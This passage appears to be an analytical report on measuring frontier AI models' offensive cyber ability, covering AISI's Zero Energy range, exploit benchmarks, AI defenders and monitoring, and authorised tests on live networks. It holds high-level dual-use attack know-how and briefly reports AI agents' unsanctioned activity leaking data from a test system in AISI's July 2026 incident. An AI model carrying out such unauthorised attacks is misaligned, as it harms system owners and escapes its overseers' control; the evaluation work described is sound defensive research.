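Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across its ten runs. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed runs averaged almost 18 each. The simple model predicts about 12 for failed runs.

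The most likely reason is that some steps are much harder than others. If the model found most steps easy and one step just after the middle very hard, failed runs would tend to end there. In the extreme case, a model would finish 30% of runs and average 22 steps if it always completed the first 17 or 18 steps, failed at the next step in 70% of runs, and otherwise always completed the rest. The token limit could have a similar effect, because a run that was going well but slowly would run out of tokens late in the chain. Differences between runs, with some starting well and others badly, would not explain the pattern, because they would make failed runs end earlier than the simple model predicts.

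The results for Claude Opus 4.6 also suggest that some steps are harder than others. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that averages 16 steps should finish about 22% of its runs, but Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten. Neither this result nor the one for Mythos Preview is conclusive. Under the same assumptions, there would be about a 9% chance of a result like Opus 4.6's and about a 5% chance of failed runs as long as Mythos Preview's.

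If a few hard steps do decide the outcome, the 30% completion rate mostly reflects how hard those steps are. A company whose network doesn't require them would be much easier to attack, and one that requires two such steps would stop 91% of attacks. A new model that could get past the one hard step might finish nearly all runs instead of 30%, without being much better at anything else. A token limit would be less of an obstacle in practice, because an attacker could pay for more tokens.

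The calculation leaves out detection. On a monitored network, each step might also alert a defender, and evaluators can lower a score to account for this if they have an estimate of how likely it is.

### Zero Energy, a hardened network with no planted route

AISI published its results from the Zero Energy range on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range. AISI worked with the security company SpecterOps, which had also helped design and build AISI's earlier ranges, according to SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the network's security design.

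Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its Windows network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system of accounts. Zorz lists some of the protections, including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine that blocks known kinds of attack (endpoint protection). The models started on a machine connected to the network, with no login for the company's systems. They had to gain administrative control of the research section and prove it by recovering a scrambled copy of an administrator's password.

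AISI had planted no route to that password. It tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model that solved the range only 78% of the time would still have a one in twenty chance of solving it 12 times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is probably above 78%.

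The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73 million tokens. Mythos Preview had up to 100 million on The Last Ones, a much weaker network, and failed in seven of its first ten runs, so longer runs alone don't explain the newer models' results. AISI saw the newer models form hypotheses about the hardened services, design experiments to test those hypotheses, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

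### What was still easier than a real company

Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team. The software could block an action it recognised, but nobody then looked for the intruder, changed passwords or disconnected a machine. This is a large omission because the attack typically took GPT-6 Astra nearly two days. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would have lasted through one of the Marlow contractor's night shifts.

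A mistake in the network's router setup also helped the models. AISI had meant them to break into the company's outward-facing machines before they could reach protected internal services, but the mistake let them skip this step by disguising their connections as coming from inside the network. All the runs had the same mistake, so the 23 successes don't show how often the models would have succeeded with the router set up correctly.

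In the models' favour, nobody told them about the router, and real companies often make this kind of mistake. A range without a planted route should test, among other things, whether models can find errors that its designers missed. The result is good evidence that the models can exploit an accidental weakness in a carefully built network, but weaker evidence that they could break into one with no such error.

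Two of the network's defences were also weaker than they could have been. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that isolates sensitive data such as login secrets, because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. It is unclear how much either weakness mattered, though many real companies are just as far behind on updates.

Some simplifications probably made the attack harder. The simulated company had no old, half-forgotten systems to exploit and no staff to trick, so attackers had fewer ways in. It was also small and kept everything on its own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services. It is unclear whether these differences made the attack easier or harder, although a model has separately found a five-step attack on AISI's own cloud platform.

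AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect what a member of the public could do with them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around these safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But switching off the safeguards doesn't exaggerate what the model itself can do, and the result is a forecast of what attackers could do with a similar model that had no effective safeguards. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come close to that description. They were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on AISI's tests of hacking tasks and simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that lag holds, an open-weight model could match Astra by the middle of 2027.

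According to Constantin, AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold. One part of that threshold is the ability to devise new attacks on hardened targets, and Zero Energy comes unusually close to testing this directly. The router mistake and the lack of defenders leave some doubt, but a developer shouldn't need to wait until a model has attacked a real company to decide on precautions.

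### The NCSC's reading

On the same day, the NCSC published its own assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which it said that the progress of advanced AI models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency as calling the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The NCSC advised organisations to reassess their risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

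The range is good evidence for this claim about what the models can do, but less direct evidence for the particular advice. Exposing fewer systems makes it harder to get into a network from outside, which is the stage that the router mistake let the models skip. AISI didn't run the range with and without the latest updates, so we can't tell from the test how much faster patching would help. Both measures are still sensible, because they make attacks harder however large the realism gap is.

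### Why the gap depends on the model

Mythos Preview may have succeeded on The Last Ones because the network was weak and its designers had left a path through it. Zero Energy removed both advantages. GPT-5.6 Sol failed there every time, but GPT-6 Astra, the next major model, succeeded in every completed run. An evaluator who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol might have wrongly concluded that hardening a network stops AI attackers.

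A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model with ability a attacks a network with difficulty d, and succeeds with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}$$

so that its chance is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. Give a weakly defended network a difficulty of 0 and a hardened one a difficulty of 4. These numbers are invented, but they show the pattern:

| Model's ability | Weakly defended | Hardened | Difference |
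|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 0.1% | 5 points |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 76 points |
| 7 | 99.9% | 95% | 5 points |

The weakest model fails on both networks and the strongest succeeds on both, so hardening makes a large difference only to the model in between. Evaluators can't measure the drop in score from hardening once and subtract it from every later score, because a correction based on the middle model would be far too large for the strongest one.

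The last row shows only that these particular kinds of hardening, on this network, were not enough to stop the Astra models. A monitored network could be much harder for them and might require abilities that improve at a different rate, so the result doesn't mean that the gap has disappeared for these models.

### Multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a different test of long attacks. Its end-to-end scenarios are built around attack trees, which are diagrams of the routes an attacker might take to reach a goal. A model has to plan, choose between routes and recover from its own mistakes. Irregular reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27% of attempts on average and GPT-6 Astra in 59%, and that Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

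On Irregular's isolated network-attack tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%, close to GPT-6 Astra's 100%. The gap between isolated and multi-stage scores was 67 percentage points for Sol and 41 for Astra. The tasks differ in other ways, so these gaps aren't exact measurements of how much chaining stages lowers scores, but they are consistent with the gap shrinking as models improve.

They also show that a long attack is more than a series of separate tasks, since Astra succeeded at every isolated task but still failed to finish the scenarios 41% of the time. Some of the difficulty must lie in combining the steps into one attack, or in skills that the isolated tasks didn't cover. Irregular is right that tests of separate tasks miss such failures. It concludes that these tests underestimate the risk, but missing failures would normally make a model look more dangerous than it is.

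GPT-6 Astra scored 59% here but had a perfect record on Zero Energy, even though AISI had hardened Zero Energy and left no planted route. Whether a test is hardened is evidently not a reliable guide to its difficulty. The router mistake and the time available may both explain some of the difference, since the typical Zero Energy run lasted more than 40 hours.

On Irregular's isolated tasks that test whether a model can evade security measures, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52%, although Astra was far better at multi-stage attacks. The evidence is thin, because Irregular's whole set of isolated tasks has only 22 challenges, divided among three areas. But if the result holds up, the improvement that allowed Astra to solve Zero Energy might help it much less against a company that monitors its network.

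### Adding defenders

AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Sperisen and colleagues also called for tests with active defenders, because they expected models to saturate passive ranges soon. Zero Energy included hardening and automated protection, but not real-time incident response.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) included some defences in its eight simulated company networks. The networks had 156 internal machines in total, of which 43 were part of an attack path and 113 were decoys. Some networks had antivirus software, and some had an AI defender that watched for suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. The attacking agent received only the address of its entry point.

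GPT-5.5 did best of the six models tested, succeeding at an average of 31.7% of the tasks on these networks. Its success rate rose to 46.3% when it was given a map of the network and details of specific weaknesses. The difference shows roughly how much an attacker's success rate falls when it has to find this information itself. These scores are not comparable with GPT-5.5's 3 complete runs out of 10 on The Last Ones, because Liu, Dai and colleagues gave credit for taking over individual machines, while AISI counted finished attacks.

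The agents wasted much of their effort on machines with no useful weakness. When antivirus software removed one of their tools, they could sometimes change it and regain access. But they repeatedly set off honeypots, which are fake services meant to expose intruders, and left warnings in the logs that a real security team could have acted on. Liu, Dai and colleagues did not report success on the same networks with the defences switched off, so we can't tell from their overall scores how much the defences reduced success. They also stopped every attempt after two hours, less than half the time the fastest successful run on Zero Energy took.

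Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, made the missing comparison. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker on two simulated networks, first alone and then against AI defenders that could change settings, close connections and replace passwords. Each session lasted 60 minutes. The attacker had to collect flags, and the table shows how many it found when the defenders also used Opus 4.6:

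| Defence | 6-machine network | 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent protecting one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The 30-machine network has a range in the second row because the researchers tried the single defender in three places. It made little difference in any of them, since the attacker could use one of many similar machines nearby. In one case the defender guarded a database that the attacker never reached. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit that defender with preventing 33% of the flags from being captured, but the attacker had missed the same number with no defence.

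Defending every machine reduced the attacker's success to zero on both networks, and the defending agent that controlled all the machines cost less than $3 to run. This is the largest effect of adding defenders in any of these experiments. Much of it came from hardening, with little need to detect attacks and respond. On the small network, the defenders finished their initial changes within 15 minutes, while the attacker had needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag when the network was undefended, so it mostly faced a network that was already secured. Zero Energy suggests that hardening alone might not stop a newer model.

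On the large network, the defenders also blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which protects the data but would shut down the business. A fair test would have to penalise the defender for lost service, as the attack-and-defence matches between AI teams did.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two more realistic networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs military and government exercises. On both, the defender had a 30-minute head start, full knowledge of the network and administrator passwords. On a military-intelligence network, the attacker took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. On a company network, the defender slowed the attack threefold and cut the number of machines lost from 11 to 6.

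The company network provides better evidence about live response, because the attacker got in and the defender had to respond. It also shows that detecting an intruder is not enough. alias2-mini, a smaller AI model made by the company where most of the researchers work, detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did. But it failed to replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out of the network, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as it had with no defender. The value of Marlow's night-time contractor would likewise depend on what they did after seeing the alert.

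These results don't show how much active defence would reduce an attacker's success in general. The paper's main comparison gives a single flag count for each arrangement, so the effect of chance is unknown. Real defenders have had longer than 30 minutes to prepare, but they often know their networks less well, and they have to distinguish an intruder from hundreds of employees doing unusual but harmless things. The attacker also had only an hour on the first two networks. An attacker with more time could wait for the defenders to restore normal service and then try again.

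Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay useful as models improve, because better models help both attack and defence. They may not help both equally. On the simple networks, alias2-mini defended as well as Opus 4.6 even though it was nearly useless as an attacker, but its defence failed on the company network. GPT-5.5 was the strongest attacker in either study of defended networks, and it is older than GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy. A competent live defender could therefore have a very different effect on the Astra models.

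## Exploit benchmarks and well-defended software

An attacker trying to enter a network or move further through it may have to break programs that their makers have spent years securing. Several benchmarks test this with flaws from real software, but they differ in how they help the agent. Two models can be almost equally good at triggering known flaws but differ widely in their ability to turn those flaws into attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one of these benchmarks in September 2026, but 39% on a version built from recent flaws. Results on live software also varied widely. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview found almost nothing new in one heavily audited library, while the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations more than tripled.

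### From a flaw to an exploit

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program misbehave. An exploit uses that flaw to do something an attacker wants, such as running their own code on the machine. Suppose Marlow Freight's accounts software mishandles invoices of an unusual length. A malformed invoice might only crash the software. To reach the payroll data, an attacker would have to craft an invoice that makes the software run their instructions.

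Modern systems make this second step harder with protections designed on the assumption that some flaws will remain. One randomises where a program keeps its data in memory, so an attacker can't know the location in advance. Another, called a sandbox, keeps a compromised component from reaching the rest of the system.

Models don't improve equally at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 got better at finding flaws but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

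### What the agent receives in advance

In the main test of *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the agent receives a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, typically about 24 words long. It has to produce an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts roughly where *CyberGym* stops. Its agent also receives an input that triggers the flaw, and has to turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code.

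*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) concentrates on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The agent gets the developers' fix, which shows which lines were wrong, but no input that triggers the flaw. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses web applications. The agent gets an application's address and a list of eight acceptable goals, such as reading private files or logging in as the administrator. In one version it also gets the public description of the flaw.

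| Benchmark | Known flaws | Main hint | Success | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 | Description | A crash | Not tested |
| ExploitGym | 898 | Description and triggering input | Unauthorised code runs | Off in the main test |
| ExploitBench | 41 | Description and repair | 16 graded steps, ending with the attacker's code running | On |
| CVE-Bench | 40 | Description, in one version | Any of eight goals | Not varied |

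Unusually, some of ExploitGym's tasks have no solution. Its makers told Epoch AI that they think 60% to 70% of the flaws are exploitable with protections off. Mythos Preview's 157 successes were 17% of all the tasks but, by that estimate, about 27% of the solvable ones. Agents also had to decide when to give up, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged a flaw unexploitable. That judgment would always be wrong in a test that guarantees a solution.

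### What a description is worth

Wang, Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, reproduced about 9.4% of the flaws in CyberGym with the description and 3.5% without it. This gap exaggerates how much an attacker needs the description, because the test counts only the intended flaw, while an attacker would accept any other. When the researchers let agents search 431 current projects freely, GPT-4.1 found seven previously unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22.

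Giving the agents of 2025 a description of the flaw made little difference on CVE-Bench. According to results collected in *CyberEvolver* (2026), the best score over five attempts was 10% (four flaws) without the description and 12.5% (five flaws) with it. By February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on 34 of the 40 tasks. OpenAI runs this test without descriptions, so adding them could have raised the score by at most ten percentage points.

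The 90% figure comes from the first version of CVE-Bench. A later audit found problems with the validity of that version's results, so *CyberEvolver* used a corrected version. Even without a description, the agent knows that the application has a critical flaw.

CyberGym has also become too easy. LLM Stats lists Mythos Preview at 83.1% and GPT-5.5 at 81.8%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the benchmark's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated. The security company depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that the difference between scores of 90% and 95% may mostly reflect tuning to the benchmark. One successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), has 920 flaws and tests agents on finding, demonstrating and repairing them.

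### What protections are worth

The most direct evidence comes from ExploitGym, because Wang, Schiller and colleagues tested the same models on the same flaws with protections off and on. They gave each model two hours per flaw with protections off, then switched the protections on and repeated only the tasks that the model had solved:

| Model | Solved with protections off | Solved again with them on | Share kept |
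|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Four other models, added together | 38 | 0 | 0% |

Protections appeared to lower Mythos Preview's success rate across all 898 flaws from 17.5% to 5.0%, and GPT-5.5's from 13.4% to 2.3%. The true effect is probably smaller, because a model that solves a task once may fail it the next time even if nothing has changed. If Mythos Preview could repeat only 80% of its successes, chance would account for about 31 of the 112 successes it lost. The models also didn't retry the tasks they had failed the first time, and might have solved some of those with protections on.

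ExploitBench shows where attacks stop. Lee and Brumley gave each model three runs per flaw and recorded the furthest stage it reached in any of them. The table counts the flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached each stage:

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
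| Gained control outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran code of its choice | 18 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 triggered two thirds of the flaws but completed no exploits. A benchmark that tested only whether a model could cause a crash would have missed most of the difference between it and Mythos Preview. CyberGym is such a benchmark, and the two models' scores on it are 1.3 points apart. Poor tools explain little of GPT-5.5's result, since it completed only one exploit even with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

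On both benchmarks, V8's protections were a much bigger obstacle for GPT-5.5 than for Mythos Preview. On ExploitGym, they stopped 24 of GPT-5.5's 27 V8 exploits and 21 of Mythos Preview's 38. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 got out of the sandbox on 2 of the 13 flaws where it had some control inside it, and Mythos Preview did so on 21 of 35. But on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, 8 of GPT-5.5's 22 exploits still worked with protections on, compared with 3 of Mythos Preview's 12. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect of protections also depends on the kind of software.

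### Why the harder test gave a higher score

Mythos Preview exploited a larger share of V8 flaws on ExploitBench with protections on than on ExploitGym with protections off, even though protections should make exploits harder to build. On ExploitBench, it exploited 18 of 41 flaws (44%). On ExploitGym, it exploited 38 of 185 (21%) with protections off and 17 (9%) with protections on.

The choice of flaws probably explains much of this. According to Epoch AI, experts know or strongly suspect that all 41 ExploitBench flaws allow an attacker to run code, while ExploitGym doesn't filter for this. ExploitBench also counts the best of three runs, and Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of the three on the flaws it exploited. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Mythos Preview's score as 21 out of 41, the best of six runs, because the paper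 adds three runs in which the test software prompted the model to keep going or wrap up.

The benchmarks also give agents different hints. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI says that ExploitBench tells the agent less about the flaw. That is debatable, because the patch shows where the mistake is, while a triggering input saves the agent from working out how to trigger it, and nobody has tested which helps more.

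Time limits also affect the models differently. ExploitBench stops a run after 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool, and ExploitGym normally stops after two hours. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues extended that limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept finding exploits, while Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

ExploitGym also rejects an exploit that uses a different flaw from the one supplied. Counting those exploits would raise Mythos Preview's total from 157 to 226 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 210, making the two models look much closer. The stricter count is better for comparing models on a given flaw, but the looser one is closer to what matters to a victim.

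Even scores from the same benchmark may not be comparable over time. CyberMaterial reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, scored 39.5% on ExploitGym. Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, scored 32.1%, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026), although OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber does better than GPT-5.5-Cyber on this test. The likely explanation is that OpenAI had built a new version of the test by August.

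Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, the Cyber-ECI, which mostly measures the ability to build exploits. On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 is about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Combining benchmarks reduces the influence of any one odd test, but it doesn't correct for simplifications that most of the tests share.

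### Old flaws and new ones

In May 2026 Lee and Brumley concluded that publicly available models couldn't reliably escape V8's sandbox. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, OpenAI then built a new version using flaws from the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0% on it. The 61-point drop has several possible explanations. Astra may have learned about the older flaws, or seen published exploits for them, during training. Lee and Brumley changed the memory layout between rounds so that a copied exploit with fixed addresses would fail, but a model could still remember how someone else solved the problem. The recent flaws may also be harder to exploit, and some may be impossible to exploit. Only the first explanation would mean that the 100% overstated Astra's ability,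 and the two scores alone aren't enough to determine how much each explanation contributes.

noze also gives Astra 42.4% on ExploitGym. In November, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's next security model, reached 48.5%. If the estimate that 60% to 70% of the flaws are exploitable also holds for OpenAI's version of the test, GPT-6 Cyber solved between 69% and 81% of the solvable tasks.

Irregular found a similar contrast between prepared tasks and real systems. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved all 22 of Irregular's isolated medium and hard tasks at least once, but only 19 of 197 challenges (about 10%) in FrontierCyber, which uses real-world targets. That result is still serious because the successes included previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra later found a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device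 that let an app alter text messages it only had permission to read.

### Searching software that people use

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Epoch AI collected the early results, which are mixed.

In curl, a widely used library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and produced four false positives. Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more, or more advanced, problems than those tools had.

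Other organisations were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models had done a year's worth of its penetration testing in under three weeks. It and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, also reported that Mythos Preview could combine minor flaws into a serious attack. Epoch AI points out that these partners received free credits and so aren't fully neutral.

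Public records also show an increase in newly recorded flaws rated high or critical. Across 21 notable organisations, the number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

Epoch AI's main alternative explanation is higher spending on the search for flaws. If spending rose fourfold, a 3.6-fold increase in flaws found would mean that slightly fewer were found per dollar than before. Nobody has published the spending figures needed to check this, but free credits on that scale must account for some of the rise.

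However, spending and ability are hard to separate, because a weak model may get little from a bigger budget. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from five and a half extra hours per task. If the same is true of searching for flaws, organisations couldn't have produced the rise by running an older model for longer. A fair test would give an old model and a new one the same budget on the same code.

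Another possibility is that earlier AI tools could already find most of these flaws, or had found the easy ones. Curl fits this explanation well. Epoch AI also cites the startup AISLE, which says small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised. That is weaker evidence, because recognising a flaw already located is easier than finding it in a large program.

Firefox is a better test because several models have searched it. Claude Opus 4.6 found crashes there before Mozilla used Mythos Preview. In November 2026, Radar Digital reported that OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 more previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. Earlier tools hadn't found everything important. Firefox is much larger than curl and changes constantly, so both results can be right. The cost of the November search isn't public, so it's unclear how much of the result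 came from the model's ability and how much from spending.

The curl result therefore doesn't contradict high benchmark scores. Every CyberGym task contains a flaw to find, but curl may have had very few left, and nobody knows how many Mythos Preview missed. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Even the curl maintainers remarked on how few false alarms there were, which matters because people have to check every report.

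OpenAI later used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8 that together let an attacker escape its sandbox. The company also reported more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that could give an attacker extra privileges. By November, its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to develop 948 working privilege-escalation exploits for the Linux kernel. These results show that models can help break current, well-defended software, although the counts don't give a success rate.

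### From an exploit to a break-in

Cheng and colleagues explain that reaching the highest stage on ExploitBench is roughly equivalent to taking control of one browser tab. To use such an exploit against Marlow, an attacker would need an employee with an outdated browser to open a malicious page. The exploit would have to work on that exact version, and the attacker would then have to get past the browser's outer sandbox, avoid the company's security software and find a way to the payroll server. The Linux kernel exploits apply at a later stage of an attack, since they give more power to someone who can already run programs on a machine.

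Lee and Brumley warn against reading their benchmark's scores as attack rates. The benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can build a useful malicious program around the exploit or keep its access afterwards. ExploitGym lets the agent reset the target after a failed attempt, which a real attacker can't do.

Other differences favour the attacker. If 5% of Marlow's 600 machines have outdated browsers, there are 30 possible ways in, and one may be enough. ExploitBench also imitates the common situation where a fix is public but many people haven't installed it. When Mythos Preview gained control outside V8's sandbox, it took about two hours on average, so a company that installs updates once a week could be exposed for days. The model's 123 main runs cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited, while Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of such a flaw.

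Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that these and other benchmarks had already given reason to expect that models could carry out the real attack in its title.

An exploit is much closer to a theft when the target is a smart contract, a program that holds and transfers cryptocurrency. The code runs on a public network, so a working exploit can take the money directly. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts that thieves had exploited after the models' training data ended. Given eight simulated attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in the simulation.

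## Authorised tests on live networks

Nobody designs a working network so that attacks on it will succeed. AI agents have still found serious weaknesses in such networks when the owners let them try. A model found a five-step attack on AISI's own cloud platform that the institute had not known about. At Stanford University, an agent built in 2025 outscored nine of ten professional testers. But in both tests the agents started with a user's account, and the people monitoring the systems knew about the test. The agents might not have got as far in an unauthorised attack.

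### AISI's attack on its own platform

AISI's researchers work on a cloud platform that the institute built on Amazon's servers. AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams spent two weeks using several leading models to attack a staging copy of the platform, a separate installation used to test changes. The copy held no real data, but its weaknesses also applied to the working version, according to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*.

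AISI assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's command-line access. The goals were to gain extra permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal login secrets.

The teams tried three methods. In the first, a coding agent reviewed the platform's source code. In the second, an agent explored the running system by itself. In the third, a security researcher worked with an agent, approved each of its actions and followed up the best leads by hand.

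The source-code review produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" flaws, but the models had assigned those ratings themselves. An engineer who knew the code found that many of the flaws were less serious than the models suggested, or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were compromises AISI had made on purpose, and others had protections elsewhere in the code that the models hadn't checked. The review was the easiest method to start, but it needed the most human work because sorting through the reports took so much of the senior engineers' time.

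Both of the other methods revealed a mistake in how the platform kept its users apart. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other people's work and data without the victims doing anything. One model found this route for under £150 in usage costs. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the mistake.

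Nobody had designed those five steps to fit together, so the result is better evidence of real-world ability than completing a planted route of the same length would be. AISI doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown. The whole project used less than £1,000 of model time, so the failures can't have cost much.

### From an alert to a response

The staging copy had the same detection systems as the working platform. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced monitor, which scans the cloud platform and has a small sensor on its machines, flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials and unexpected traffic from the staging copy.

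In March 2026 the NCSC had described the attack activity of current models as noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). AISI's experience supports "noisy" more strongly than "easy to detect", since how easily the agents were detected depended on the monitoring product. Using a staging copy may also make the better monitor look more effective than it would be on a busier network, because odd traffic stands out more where few people are working. AISI doesn't say whether the monitor flagged any of the five steps that mattered, or how soon.

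A test at Sophos, a security company, set off far more alarms. Its staff gave the AI agent OpenClaw hacking tools and access to an old internal network that was still in use. McKerchar writes in *We let OpenClaw loose on an internal network. Here's what it found* that the activity triggered a large number of alerts. But Sophos had chosen speed and coverage over stealth, so the test is weak evidence of how well an agent can avoid detection when it tries.

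An alert stops an attack only if someone reads it, believes it and acts in time. Suppose that each step of a five-step attack on Marlow has a 30% chance of setting off an alert. The chance of at least one alert is then

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

Now suppose that the night-time contractor dismisses half of all alerts as harmless, and can cut the attacker off in time only after an alert in the first three steps. The chance of stopping the attack is

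$$1 - 0.85^3 \approx 39\%$$

A vendor could truthfully say that the monitor detects 83% of such attacks, although more than half of them would succeed.

Delay was a problem in AISI's own incident in July 2026. The agents' unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI discovered it on the 28th, when its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but this was up to three days after the activity began.

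### Searching the government's code

The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the government's science and technology department, ran a similar exercise with help from AISI. Its teams searched published source code and did not attack any live network. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings across nine government organisations in a month, with £13,000 spent on model use.

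That works out at about £32 per finding, but a finding is often only a lead. Some of the 407 were critical flaws that could have let outsiders get past a login or run their own code. Others were already known and covered by existing protections. The centre doesn't say how many were in each group. The £32 also excludes staff time, which AISI's source-code review suggests could be the larger cost.

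The centre found that agents produced possible flaws much faster than people could check them. One team dealt with this by passing each finding through six stages, in which AI agents challenged the previous stage's conclusions. In one case, an agent downgraded a flaw after finding a backup protection, the kind of check that AISI's source-code reviews had often missed. A person still verified the results and removed false positives.

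How teams organised the work mattered more than which model they used, and the centre says many leading and slightly weaker models are about equally good at scanning code. Similarly, every model AISI tried found something worth fixing, but the most capable models were the ones that combined several flaws into an attack. The exploit benchmarks also showed larger differences between models in exploiting flaws than in triggering them.

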